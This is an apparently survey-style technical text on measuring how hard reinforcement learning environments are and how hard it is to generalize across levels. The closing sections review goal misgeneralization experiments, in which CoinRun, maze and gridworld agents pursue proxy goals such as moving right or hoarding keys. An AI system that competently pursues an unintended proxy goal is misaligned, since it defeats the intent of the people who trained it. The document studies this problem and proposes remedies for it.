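Random weight guessing samples neural networks with random weights instead of listing every policy. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020), Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu drew 10,000 networks for each of three simple designs and ran every network for 20 episodes on each of five classic control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the networks solved the task, so random guessing would find a solution in about 30 tries. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a large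 share of the networks got the lowest possible score, which suggests that the task demands good exploration.

The design of the random networks can change their scores. In a version of MountainCar with continuous controls, the best 0.1% of networks with two hidden layers reached a score of 73.5. That score fell to zero when Oller and colleagues added bias terms (constant inputs) to the same networks. They left open whether the distribution of random networks' scores predicts how well learning algorithms do.

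Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) took up this question in *Policy Information Capacity*. Their measure PIC is the mutual information between a network's random weights, Θ, and its return, R:

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ = θ)]

In this formula, θ is one set of weights, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. PIC is high if returns vary widely between networks but each network's return is consistent. If chance alone determines the return, the two terms are equal and PIC is zero.

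A variant called POIC replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable, O, for whether the episode was optimal:

POIC = H(O) − E[H(O | Θ = θ)]

P(O = 1) = exp((r − r_max) / η)

An episode with the highest possible return, r_max, counts as optimal with probability 1. The temperature η sets how quickly that probability falls for lower returns, and Furuta and colleagues choose the η that makes POIC largest.

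They estimated both measures on 12 control tasks, using 56,000 random networks and 1,000 episodes per network. They estimated each task's true difficulty by averaging the normalized scores of many learning algorithms on it.

| Measure from untrained networks | Correlation with learning algorithms' average score |
|---|---|
| POIC | 0.81 |
| Variance of returns | 0.37 |
| Entropy of returns | −0.35 |

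POIC was clearly the best of these, but with only 12 tasks, its correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. PIC correlated less closely with the algorithms' scores and did better at predicting the results of random search, with a correlation of 0.40. The scores of random search and the learning algorithms had a correlation of only 0.14, so a task that random search solves easily may still be hard for a learning algorithm.

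Unlike bad-policy density, PIC and POIC change with reward shaping. Furuta and colleagues compared 16 reward functions on each of two navigation and reaching tasks, and both measures tended to be higher for the rewards that PPO learned from more successfully.

On both measures, a very easy environment can score as low as a very hard one. PIC and POIC are about 0.011 bits whether 1 in 1,024 deterministic policies reaches the coin or all but 1 in 1,024 do, because in both cases almost every policy gets the same return.

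The strong correlation for POIC is also hard to reconcile with the robot-arm tests by Nkhumise and colleagues, where tasks with sparse rewards scored as easier than tasks with frequent ones. Those tests compared closely matched tasks. For example, the two-joint arm had the same total length as one of the single-joint arms, so the two differed only in the number of joints. POIC may distinguish very different tasks reasonably well but be unreliable for comparing two versions of the same task, which experimenters usually need to do when making an environment harder.

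### Difficulty for whom?

The main objection to all these numbers is that they depend on which agents are tested. If we replace agent C with a second copy of A in the three-level example, the average ability rises. Resetting that average to zero then lowers the hard level's difficulty from 1.10 to 0.37, although the level itself hasn't changed.

This shift moves every level by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. But using a different kind of agent can. Tabular Q-learning did better than DQN in small grids and worse in *Breakout*, so the difficulty ranking of these environments could be reversed between tabular and deep agents. If the results included both kinds of agent, a single ability score could not describe each agent well.

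Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo accept that their measures depend on the population of agents. They recommend keeping the task parameters fixed when scoring new agents and re-estimating them only when the population has changed substantially. They also suggest including agents whose relative ability we know in advance, such as versions of one algorithm with more or fewer resources.

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, object more strongly. They argue that if we estimate difficulty from one model's failures, we are measuring that model's weaknesses and not the difficulty of the environment. They study language-model agents that work through a computer's command line, and they describe a solution as a series of scenarios and the skill that each one calls for. They define difficulty as

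D = Σₜ [ −log p(scenarioₜ) − log p(skillₜ | scenarioₜ) ]

The probabilities are meant to reflect how common each scenario and skill is in general. A task is harder if its solution has more steps or involves rarer scenarios and skills. A model's weakness is the extra difficulty a task has when the model's own probabilities replace the general ones.

Fan and colleagues tested the idea by having a team of AI agents modify tasks over 15 generations, adding steps or substituting a new scenario or skill. When the agents could change large parts of a task at once, the pass rates of three models (Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) all fell to zero. When they could change only one scenario and skill at a time, solutions grew longer but pass rates fluctuated and stayed above zero, so longer tasks were not reliably harder.

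These results show that changes designed without looking at a model's failures can make tasks harder for several models, but they don't make difficulty independent of a population. Fan and colleagues propose estimating the general probabilities by searching the web, which reflects what people have written about. They also chose starting tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved at most half the time.

The best reply to the objection is that difficulty is always relative to agents. The state-count bound applies to systematic tabular agents, and the effective horizon applies to agents that explore at random. IRT makes this dependence explicit because the table shows which agents were included. The difficulty values become misleading only if someone applies them to a different kind of agent without checking that the tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty.

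### Predicting difficulty without running agents

A new task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty, and running agents on it can be expensive. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of coding tasks by fitting the one-parameter model to published results. They then trained a linear model to predict those estimates from features of the problem statement, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. Some features were a language model's ratings, for example of how much specialist knowledge the task requires. Others were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text.

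They also treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Leaderboards rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other, so splitting ability this way makes it possible to put their tasks on one scale.

The table shows how well the predictions separated successes from failures. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. The baseline uses only past success rates, and the upper limit comes from fitting IRT to all the results, including those on the test tasks.

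| Test | Baseline | With task features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The features improved predictions in every case, but on unseen benchmarks the improvement was only about a third of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. Ge and colleagues describe these predictions as a coarse first estimate.

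Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show that AUC can make such predictions look better than they are. If one agent is much more capable than another, we can often guess which attempt succeeded without knowing anything about the tasks. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.72. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.81, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. The baselines in the table are high for the same reason, so the improvement over the baseline is more informative than the AUC.

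Krsteski and Meyer instead measured the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within each benchmark. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation and cybersecurity. One feature they used to predict difficulty was a language model's word-by-word uncertainty as it read another model's reasoning about the task.

| Features | New tasks from known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
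|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty of one language model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

In a variant of this test, predictions using the full set of features put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time for known benchmarks and 60% for unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions could help a designer choose among candidate tasks for an existing benchmark. They are too inaccurate to establish that a particular new task is harder than an old one, as researchers might need to do when training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones. Researchers can also try to predict difficulty by rating each task's demands on separate abilities.

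The errors can be useful too. One coding task in SWE-bench Verified was much harder for agents than its features suggested, and an OpenAI audit had found that its description left out necessary information. Another was easier than expected, and the same audit had discussed it as a case of contamination, in which models had probably seen the solution in training. These two cases are hand-picked, but they show how a fitted difficulty can combine the skill a task requires with faults in the task and the agents' familiarity with it.

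## How does difficulty of generalizing differ from difficulty of learning?

Researchers measure how well an agent generalizes by comparing its scores on levels it has seen with its scores on new ones.

### Levels as contexts

A contextual MDP formally describes a set of levels as a family of MDPs, one for each value of a context. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) let the context determine the transition rules and the rewards, while all the MDPs share the same states and actions. The definition in *Explore-Go* (2024), which covers several Procgen and MiniGrid environments, makes the context part of the state and keeps it fixed throughout an episode. The context is the seed that generates the level in CoinRun, and the position of the coin in the corridor.

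In the usual test, the agent trains on one set of contexts and then plays others without further training. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that the two sets have no contexts in common. The generalization gap is then

gap = average return on training levels − average return on new levels

In the corridor, an agent trained with the coin on the right may learn to always go right. If the only new level has the coin on the left, that agent has a gap of 1.

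*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar name for another quantity, the difference between the agent's average return over all contexts and that of the best single policy. An agent that fails equally on training levels and new levels has no gap in the usual sense but a large one under this definition.

### CoinRun and Procgen in 2018 and 2019

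To see how the gap depends on the number of training levels, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. They ran the whole experiment five times with each of two networks, a small three-layer one and a larger one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

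| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

IMPALA needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap below two percentage points, and the small network needed 16,000. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

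When the small network trained on more levels, it did worse on those levels but better on new ones, so learning became harder as generalizing became easier. Changes that slow learning can also help generalization. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, they had to double the training time, but scores on new levels improved more than with any standard remedy for overfitting they had tried.

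They also tested two other environments, this time giving the IMPALA network a memory. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to collect several coins scattered around a larger level. In RandomMazes, it has to solve a maze while seeing only the area near it. CoinRun-Platforms was much harder to learn, and agents were still improving after two billion steps. But with 6,400 training levels, they averaged 11.7 points on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. In RandomMazes, agents with 16,000 training levels solved 99% of them after only 256 million steps, but 87% of new mazes. That gap closed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training levels.

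So the environment that was harder to learn needed far fewer levels. This may be partly because the CoinRun-Platforms agents were still far from mastering the game, in which agents trained on unlimited levels eventually averaged about 20 points. An agent that has not yet mastered its training levels has had less chance to overfit to them.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. The paper attributes this to the mix of easier and harder levels, which acts as a curriculum. Adding levels can therefore make an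 environment easier to learn as well as easier to generalize in.

In another test, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, as in many Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When tested on levels in random order, their scores showed they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Later agents, and what the gap can hide

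Larger and better-designed networks have reduced the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels, but not closed it. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, most of their agents reached about 0.9 on the training levels. The best score on new levels was 0.674.

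That agent used a variant of IMPALA that averages each visual feature over the whole image, and it saw images of 112 × 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 × 64. With this variant, the gap was about 0.3 at 48 × 48 pixels and 0.23 at 112 × 112. The standard IMPALA network gained little from higher resolution, and its best score on new levels was 0.527. As with DQN on the frozen lake, a measure based only on the rules and rewards would not reflect the effect of image resolution.

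A small gap can also be misleading, because agents that do badly everywhere have one too. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends comparing scores with those of random play on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, then tested each agent both "sampled", where it picks actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned, and "greedy", where it always takes the most probable action.

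| Game and action rule | Score on new levels | Random play on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, sampled | 5.93 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| Miner, greedy | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Heist, sampled | 2.88 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| Heist, greedy | 0.45 | 3.15 | 0.71 |

In both games, the greedy rule gives the smaller gap, even though the greedy agents score worse than random play. Researchers often don't choose the rule deliberately. Keshari looked at eleven published codebases that test Procgen agents on new levels, and nine don't set the rule explicitly in their test code.

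In Heist, Keshari's agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on training levels, where random play scores 3.54, but did no better than random play on new levels. They had clearly learned something, but none of it measurably improved their play on new levels. However, the exploring agents of Zisselman and colleagues solved most new Heist levels after training on the same number of levels. Keshari's agents were also weak by Procgen standards, so these results mostly apply to experiments with little computation.

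### A tree in which every level is easy

Even with many levels, an agent may not be able to generalize in a reasonable number of steps. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) construct a family of levels in which an agent can solve any single level efficiently, but finding one policy that works on all of them takes exponentially many steps.

All the levels share one binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right H times to reach a leaf. Only the rewards differ between levels, and only by about 1/H at any one step. Halfway down, the tree has split into 2^(H/2 − 1) subtrees. One of these, chosen at random, contains a hidden path that earns a total of 1 on every level. Each of the other subtrees also contains a path worth 1. On any given level, this path is in the same position in all of them, but it moves from level to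 level.

To solve a single level, the agent can pick any subtree, search its upper layers until it finds where the rewards begin, and follow them to a leaf. In the simplest version of the construction, this takes about 2 × 100³ (two million) tries if H is 100. But the path it finds is almost certainly useless on other levels. To do well on all of them, the agent has to find the one subtree, out of 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion), that contains the hidden path.

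Malik and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs exponentially many interactions here, even if the agent can draw unlimited new levels and try any action in any state without having to get there first. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from a shortage of levels. The effective horizon doesn't reflect this difficulty. By the rough estimate used for the corridor, it is only about 26 on each of these levels, although an episode lasts 100 steps.

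### How similar do levels have to be?

If the rewards at each step differ between levels by much less than 1/H, the total difference over an episode is small, so a good policy for one level is good for all of them. The same is true when the transition probabilities differ only slightly. In the tree, the rewards differ just enough to hide the shared path.

Malik and colleagues define two conditions. Under Weak Proximity, rewards and transitions are similar across levels, and a single policy is nearly optimal on every level from the starting state. The tree meets this condition, so Weak Proximity does not guarantee efficient generalization. Strong Proximity requires one policy to be nearly optimal on every level from every state. The tree does not meet this condition, because once the agent enters a wrong subtree, no single policy is good on all levels.

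If Strong Proximity holds and the levels share the same deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm can find a good policy. At each step, it samples some levels and estimates the best return the agent could still get on each one after each action. It then commits to the action with the highest average. This is similar to GORP, except that it assumes optimal play after the action and averages over levels. It would fail in the tree, because the best return in every subtree is 1 on every level, so the averages are tied.

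The number of levels it samples at each step is

n = (H²/ε²) log(2HA/δ)

Here A is the number of actions, ε is the acceptable loss in return and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 67,000. n grows only polynomially with episode length and doesn't depend on how much rewards differ between levels. So whether the levels share a good policy matters more than whether their rewards are similar.

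The tree construction proves that a family of levels can be easy to learn one at a time and still be practically impossible to generalize over. However, it is a worst case, and CoinRun is evidently very different, since agents closed the generalization gap there with a few thousand levels. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that their positive result is several steps removed from practice.

### Learning from one context, or from a few

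In more recent theoretical work, Chapman and colleagues study what an agent can infer in the extreme case of a single training context, such as one strength of gravity. They assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the context, and that the agent observes how fast they change. The agent can then estimate what would have happened under slightly different gravity and train on these estimates as well.

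For a fixed policy, and under some further smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated values provably grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. The errors followed this pattern in a gridworld where the context was the chance of slipping. In simulated control tasks, agents trained this way mostly did about as well as agents that had actually trained in nearby contexts.

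Distance from the training context is a natural measure of generalization difficulty for quantities such as gravity or mass. Distance doesn't work for mazes, where a wall is either there or not, or for CoinRun seeds, because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different levels.

Wang and colleagues study agents that learn from recordings made in n environments. Their bound on the agent's loss separates the difficulty of generalizing from the difficulty of learning. The first term shrinks with 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many environments. The second depends on how well the recordings from each environment cover good behaviour. More recordings from the same environments can reduce the second term but not the first.

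The agent also has to know which recordings come from the same environment. Wang and colleagues give an example with two environments and three actions. In the recordings, the middle action appears only where it earns 0, and each of the other actions appears only where it earns 1. An agent that pools the recordings will learn to avoid the middle action. On average over the two environments, the policy it learns earns 0, while the middle action earns 0.5.

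### Inductive bias complexity

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the network. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a measure that is meant to depend only on the task and the training data. They start with a very large set of hypotheses, which are possible mappings from inputs to outputs, such as policies. They then ask what fraction of the hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly also do well on new data. The inductive bias complexity is the negative logarithm of this fraction:

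I = −log P( test error ≤ ε | training error = 0 )

If 1 in 1,024 of these hypotheses generalizes, the designer has to supply 10 bits of information (I) through an inductive bias, which is anything that favours some hypotheses over others, such as the choice of network.

Suppose the corridor's walls have m panels, each painted in one of r shades, and the coin is always on the right. The agent trains with one pattern of shades and has to reach the coin with all the others. If a policy can choose a different action in each cell for each pattern, it needs ten correct choices per new pattern, so each one adds 10 bits. There are rᵐ patterns in total, and

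I = 10(rᵐ − 1) bits

With two panels and ten shades, this is 990 bits. Doubling the shades to twenty raises it to 3,990 bits, and doubling the panels to four instead raises it to 99,990.

Boopathy and colleagues' general estimate grows similarly, roughly as (1/δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary and δ is the resolution, the smallest difference between inputs that matters. The estimate is exponential in m, but for a fixed m it is only polynomial in 1/δ. They conclude that designers who want a harder benchmark should add dimensions of variation instead of finer detail.

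They also estimated the measure for several reinforcement learning tasks. Among three simulated robots, Reacher, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, it was higher for those with more observation and action dimensions. In a version of CartPole where the agent gets noisy readings and may need several of them to choose well, the measure grew exponentially with the number of readings.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

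Boopathy and colleagues define the reinforcement learning task as acting well in unseen states, and they note that the environment may be fixed. Their framework can also include changing environments, but their experiments did not estimate the measure for any. The estimates therefore don't cover generalization to new levels, which is the main problem for this topic.

The estimates also depend heavily on the resolution δ, which the researchers set by hand to 0.001 for all the reinforcement learning tasks. In noisy CartPole with two readings, m is 4, so setting δ to 0.01 would have made the estimate about 10,000 times smaller. Polynomial growth can be very fast when m is large. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that m is 48 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so halving δ would multiply the complexity by about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion.

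A deeper problem is that the measure treats all hypotheses as equally likely. ImageNet has an inductive bias complexity of about 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that, with the same set of hypotheses, this figure would not change if the correct output were zero for every picture, or if a randomly chosen function determined the outputs. In the painted corridor, the rule "always go right" takes as many bits as a rule that assigns an arbitrary route to each pattern. A network could easily learn to ignore the walls, but it would have no way to guess arbitrary routes for patterns it had never seen.

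Adding training data also barely reduces the measure, even when the amount grows by many orders of magnitude. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few thousand levels were enough for a suitable network to generalize. The measure may describe how much a learner with no biases would lack, but real networks start with strong biases. Boopathy and colleagues checked that their rankings matched intuition, but did not test whether the measure predicts how well reinforcement learning agents do on new levels. So there is little reason yet to use it to predict a generalization gap.

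### Which learning measures could be adapted?

Measures calculated for one level at a time can't reflect generalization difficulty, because they leave out how the levels are related. This rules out the diameter, the value norm, the sub-optimality gaps and the effective horizon in their usual forms. Merging all the levels into one large MDP doesn't solve the problem. The merged corridor, with both coin positions, has 42 states whether the agent trains on one level or both, but the agent only has to generalize if it trains on one.

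Bad-policy density could reflect the difficulty of generalizing if we counted only policies that solve the training levels. It would then be closely related to inductive bias complexity. Suppose a policy for the ordinary corridor can choose a different action in each cell for each coin position. Of the policies that solve the level with the coin on the right, 1,023 in 1,024 fail when the coin is on the left. If we train on both levels, every policy we count solves both. But this count still doesn't account for which policies a real algorithm tends to find.

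Memory improvability could also measure the difficulty of generalizing if, like Ghosh and colleagues, we treat what the limited training levels leave unknown as hidden information. We would compare an ordinary agent on new levels with one that knows which of the possible environments it is in. However, a realistic set of possible environments is hard to construct for anything as complex as CoinRun.

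Item response theory is probably the easiest method to adapt. If each level is in the training set for some agents and new to others, we can fit two difficulties for it, one for each group. The CoinRun averages for the IMPALA network give a rough estimate of the difference. On the one-parameter model's log-odds scale, new levels are 4.4 units harder than training levels for agents trained on 100 levels, and 0.6 units harder for agents trained on 4,000. With results for each level, we could also separate levels that are hard for every agent from those that are hard only for agents that haven't seen them.

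## Does a harder environment change which goal an agent learns?

An agent can also score badly on new levels because it competently pursues the wrong goal. If harder environments made this more likely, a measure of difficulty would help predict it. But most experiments on goal misgeneralization have varied how often the training levels reveal which goal is intended, rather than difficulty.

### Moving the coin during training

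Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training instead of at the right-hand end of the level. They recorded how often each agent died or got stuck on training levels, and how often it reached the end without getting the coin on levels where the coin was placed randomly.

When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins than when the coin was always at the end, and larger shares helped more. The researchers didn't test any share between 0% and 2%, so a smaller one might have been enough.

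An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The researchers think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the coin lay behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

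Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident. They then varied the range of positions where the coin could appear in training. Agents trained with coins placed across the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

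The original training levels don't even determine which wrong goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. So the agent had learned to keep moving right, even though its critic assigned the most value to reaching the wall.

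### Corners, colours and keys

In a maze version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step, up to size 16. Results improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

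In the other maze, the agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 trials and excludes cases where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that part of this preference came more from the shrinking of the maze image shown to the agent than from colour or shape as people see them. The shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. When they redrew the objects so that both were always visible and used small mazes without dead ends, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

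Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Yellow in these images combines the red and green colour channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. With a black background, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

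The agents in each set trained in the same environment, at the same difficulty, but ended up with different preferences. A measure of the environment alone could therefore at best predict how often agents learn each goal, not which goal a particular agent will learn.

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, Langosco and colleagues provided twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. In testing, they provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The researchers suggest that keys became a goal partly because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. This explanation involves difficulty,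 but they didn't test it by making the chests easier or harder to open.

### Longer episodes

Shah and colleagues changed the length of the task. In their Monster Gridworld, a 14 × 14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple. It loses 1 point for colliding with a monster unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

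In tests lasting 200 steps, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, even after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes.

Longer training episodes therefore led to the intended goal, probably because only they regularly included a period when shields are useless, and not because they were harder. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields loses little in a short episode. Short episodes that sometimes began without monsters might have had the same effect.

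In another experiment, the agent's growing skill exposed the ambiguity. The agent in Tree Gridworld gets a point for each tree it chops down and learns continuously, without the board ever being reset. If n trees are standing, the chance that a new one grows at each step is

r = max( 10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) )

The chance that a new tree grows is 30% with ten trees, about 9% with one and one in a million with none. At first the agent was too clumsy to run out of trees, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then improved enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. If chopping had been harder to learn, the problem would presumably have appeared later.

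### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how many distinguishing levels an agent needs in training. In these levels, pursuing the proxy goal can lower the agent's return on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin, C. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Alpha (α) is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and beta (β) is their share in deployment. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the analysis allows it to stop up to ε below the best average return. Returns range from 0 to 1.

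They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy that is good enough to pass training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. There it falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than βC. The main step of the proof is short. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so

average training return ≥ best possible return − α ≥ best possible return − ε

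In the corridor, suppose the coin is on the left in 1% of training episodes. The policy "go right" gets an average return of 0.99, and "go to the coin" gets 1. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best return, it can stop at "go right", which gets a return of 0 if the coin is always on the left in deployment. The theorem shows only that this is possible. How likely it is depends on which policies the network and the algorithm tend to find.

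To see what happens in practice, the researchers built three gridworlds modelled on the earlier experiments, each a 13 × 13 board with randomly placed walls. They trained agents with PPO on randomly drawn levels, varying alpha from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table's last column shows roughly what alpha had to be before the agents stopped misgeneralizing.

| Gridworld | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Alpha needed |
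|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese is usually elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are usually apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

When alpha was too low, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they did badly on the intended goal but reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The agents were therefore capable but had learned the wrong goal.

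### Why did plain mazes need more than CoinRun?

In CoinRun, making 2% of the levels distinguishing was enough for a large improvement, while two of the gridworlds needed about 10%. We might expect the opposite if harder environments needed more distinguishing levels, since CoinRun has moving monsters and detailed graphics and the gridworlds are plain boards.

The comparison is weak evidence about difficulty because so much else differed:

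- **The criterion.** The CoinRun result is a large drop in the number of missed coins, while the gridworld figures mark where the average return on distinguishing levels recovers.
- **What the agent sees.** CoinRun agents see pictures, and the gridworld agents see grids of yes-or-no values.
- **The training settings.** The learning rate was ten times as high in CoinRun. CoinRun agents also trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, while the standard gridworld agents kept getting new ones.
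- **The levels counted as distinguishing.** In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing, so these levels give no evidence about the goal.
- **The proxy itself.** Going right, reaching a corner and collecting keys may not be equally easy to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin still collects more than half of the randomly placed coins, so with random coins in 2% of levels, it loses only about 1% of the total reward. This small loss makes the CoinRun result more surprising, since agents in Cheese in the Corner could still misgeneralize when several per cent of the levels distinguished the two goals.

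Comparing the gridworlds with each other is more informative. Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish have the same board size, moves, reward for cheese and 128-step limit, yet one needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as the other. Keys and Chests, a more complex task with several stages, needed about the same share as Cheese in the Corner. These results don't suggest that the required share rises with difficulty, but three environments are too few to rule this out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also did not calculate any difficulty measure for them.

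A further experiment suggests that the proxy is a cause of misgeneralization. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even standard training was fairly robust at small values of alpha. Adding more copies of the dish's position made misgeneralization much more likely. The copies don't change the states, moves or rewards, so the state count and the effective horizon stay the same.

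### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, which here is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. In their notation, G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ. Minimax expected regret chooses the policy with the smallest regret in the worst case:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

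Suppose an adversary picks the training levels to maximize the agent's regret. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the left, so the adversary keeps choosing that level, even if it was rare before. An agent that goes to the coin has a regret of 0 on every level, so the adversary can't find a level where that agent does poorly.

The researchers prove that any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on the intended goal, for every distribution of the available levels. The guarantee doesn't depend on alpha or require identifying the proxy goal in advance. But distinguishing levels must be available for training and have correct rewards.

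The guarantee is weaker when information is hidden from the agent. Suppose the agent can't see the coin, which is at the right end in 90% of deployment episodes. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret goes to each end half the time and earns 0.5 on average, whereas always going right would earn 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified bound that allows for this difference, which is 0.4 in this example.

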